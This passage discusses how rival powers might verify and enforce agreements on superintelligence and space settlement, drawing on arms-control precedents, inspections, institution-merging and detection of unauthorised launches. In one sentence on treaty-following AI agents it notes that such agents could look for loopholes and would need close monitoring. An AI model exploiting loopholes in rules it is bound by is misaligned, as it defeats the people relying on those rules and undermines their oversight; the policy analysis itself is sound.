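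Michael Dickens replied that countries able to cooperate that closely should first agree not to build superintelligence until they know how to make it safe. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on general principles and leaving wiser people or machines to work out the terms later. His proposal would avoid many early mistakes, but everyone would have to trust whoever interpreted the principles.

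### How would anyone check?

In the example, a power that became certain of winning could nearly double its share by breaking the agreement. Forethought suggests that the two sides could prevent this by growing at the same rate, so that neither became strong enough to defeat the other. This would require that each side could see what the other was building, that no single act of cheating would be enough to win, and that both cared enough about the future to value continued cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in their nuclear arms treaties, which they checked with satellites and inspections.

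They also agreed to limit their missile defences, so that each would remain vulnerable to the other and neither would dare to attack. This shows a tension between two of Assadi's conditions. Strong defences let a group ignore its rivals, but they also let it break a treaty without fearing punishment, so the treaty could become worthless if only one side had such defences.

Forethought also considers building an impartial military force that neither country controls, with AI systems to enforce the agreement. A less drastic step would be for the two powers to merge some of their institutions, as European countries did partly to make war between them less likely. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of measures could work, but warns that a country might secretly develop the technology it needed to break away.

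Secrecy is especially hard to prevent when the same technology has both peaceful and military uses. For example, a fast ship that could carry settlers could also be a weapon. According to E-International Relations, the United States refused to negotiate a proposed treaty against weapons in space on the grounds that nobody could verify it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes a similar difficulty for the treaty it proposes, because inspectors would have to tell dangerous AI research from harmless work.

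AI might also help with enforcement. The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* discusses AI agents that would obey treaties, but lists several obstacles. Countries might object to the close monitoring needed to check that the agents were complying. They might also break their promises to share the gains from AI, and the agents could look for loopholes.

The most important task for a treaty on settling space might be detecting ships that leave without permission, since a single ship could be enough to start a new civilisation. Detection would be easiest while everybody still lived in one solar system. Even so, if inspectors had a 99% chance of catching each illegal launch and rivals made 100 attempts, there would be a 63% chance that at least one got through.

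One missed launch doesn't have to ruin the agreement while others can still build faster ships and overtake the illegal one. Inspectors could therefore miss some illegal launches at first, but they would need to catch almost all of them by the time technology stopped improving.
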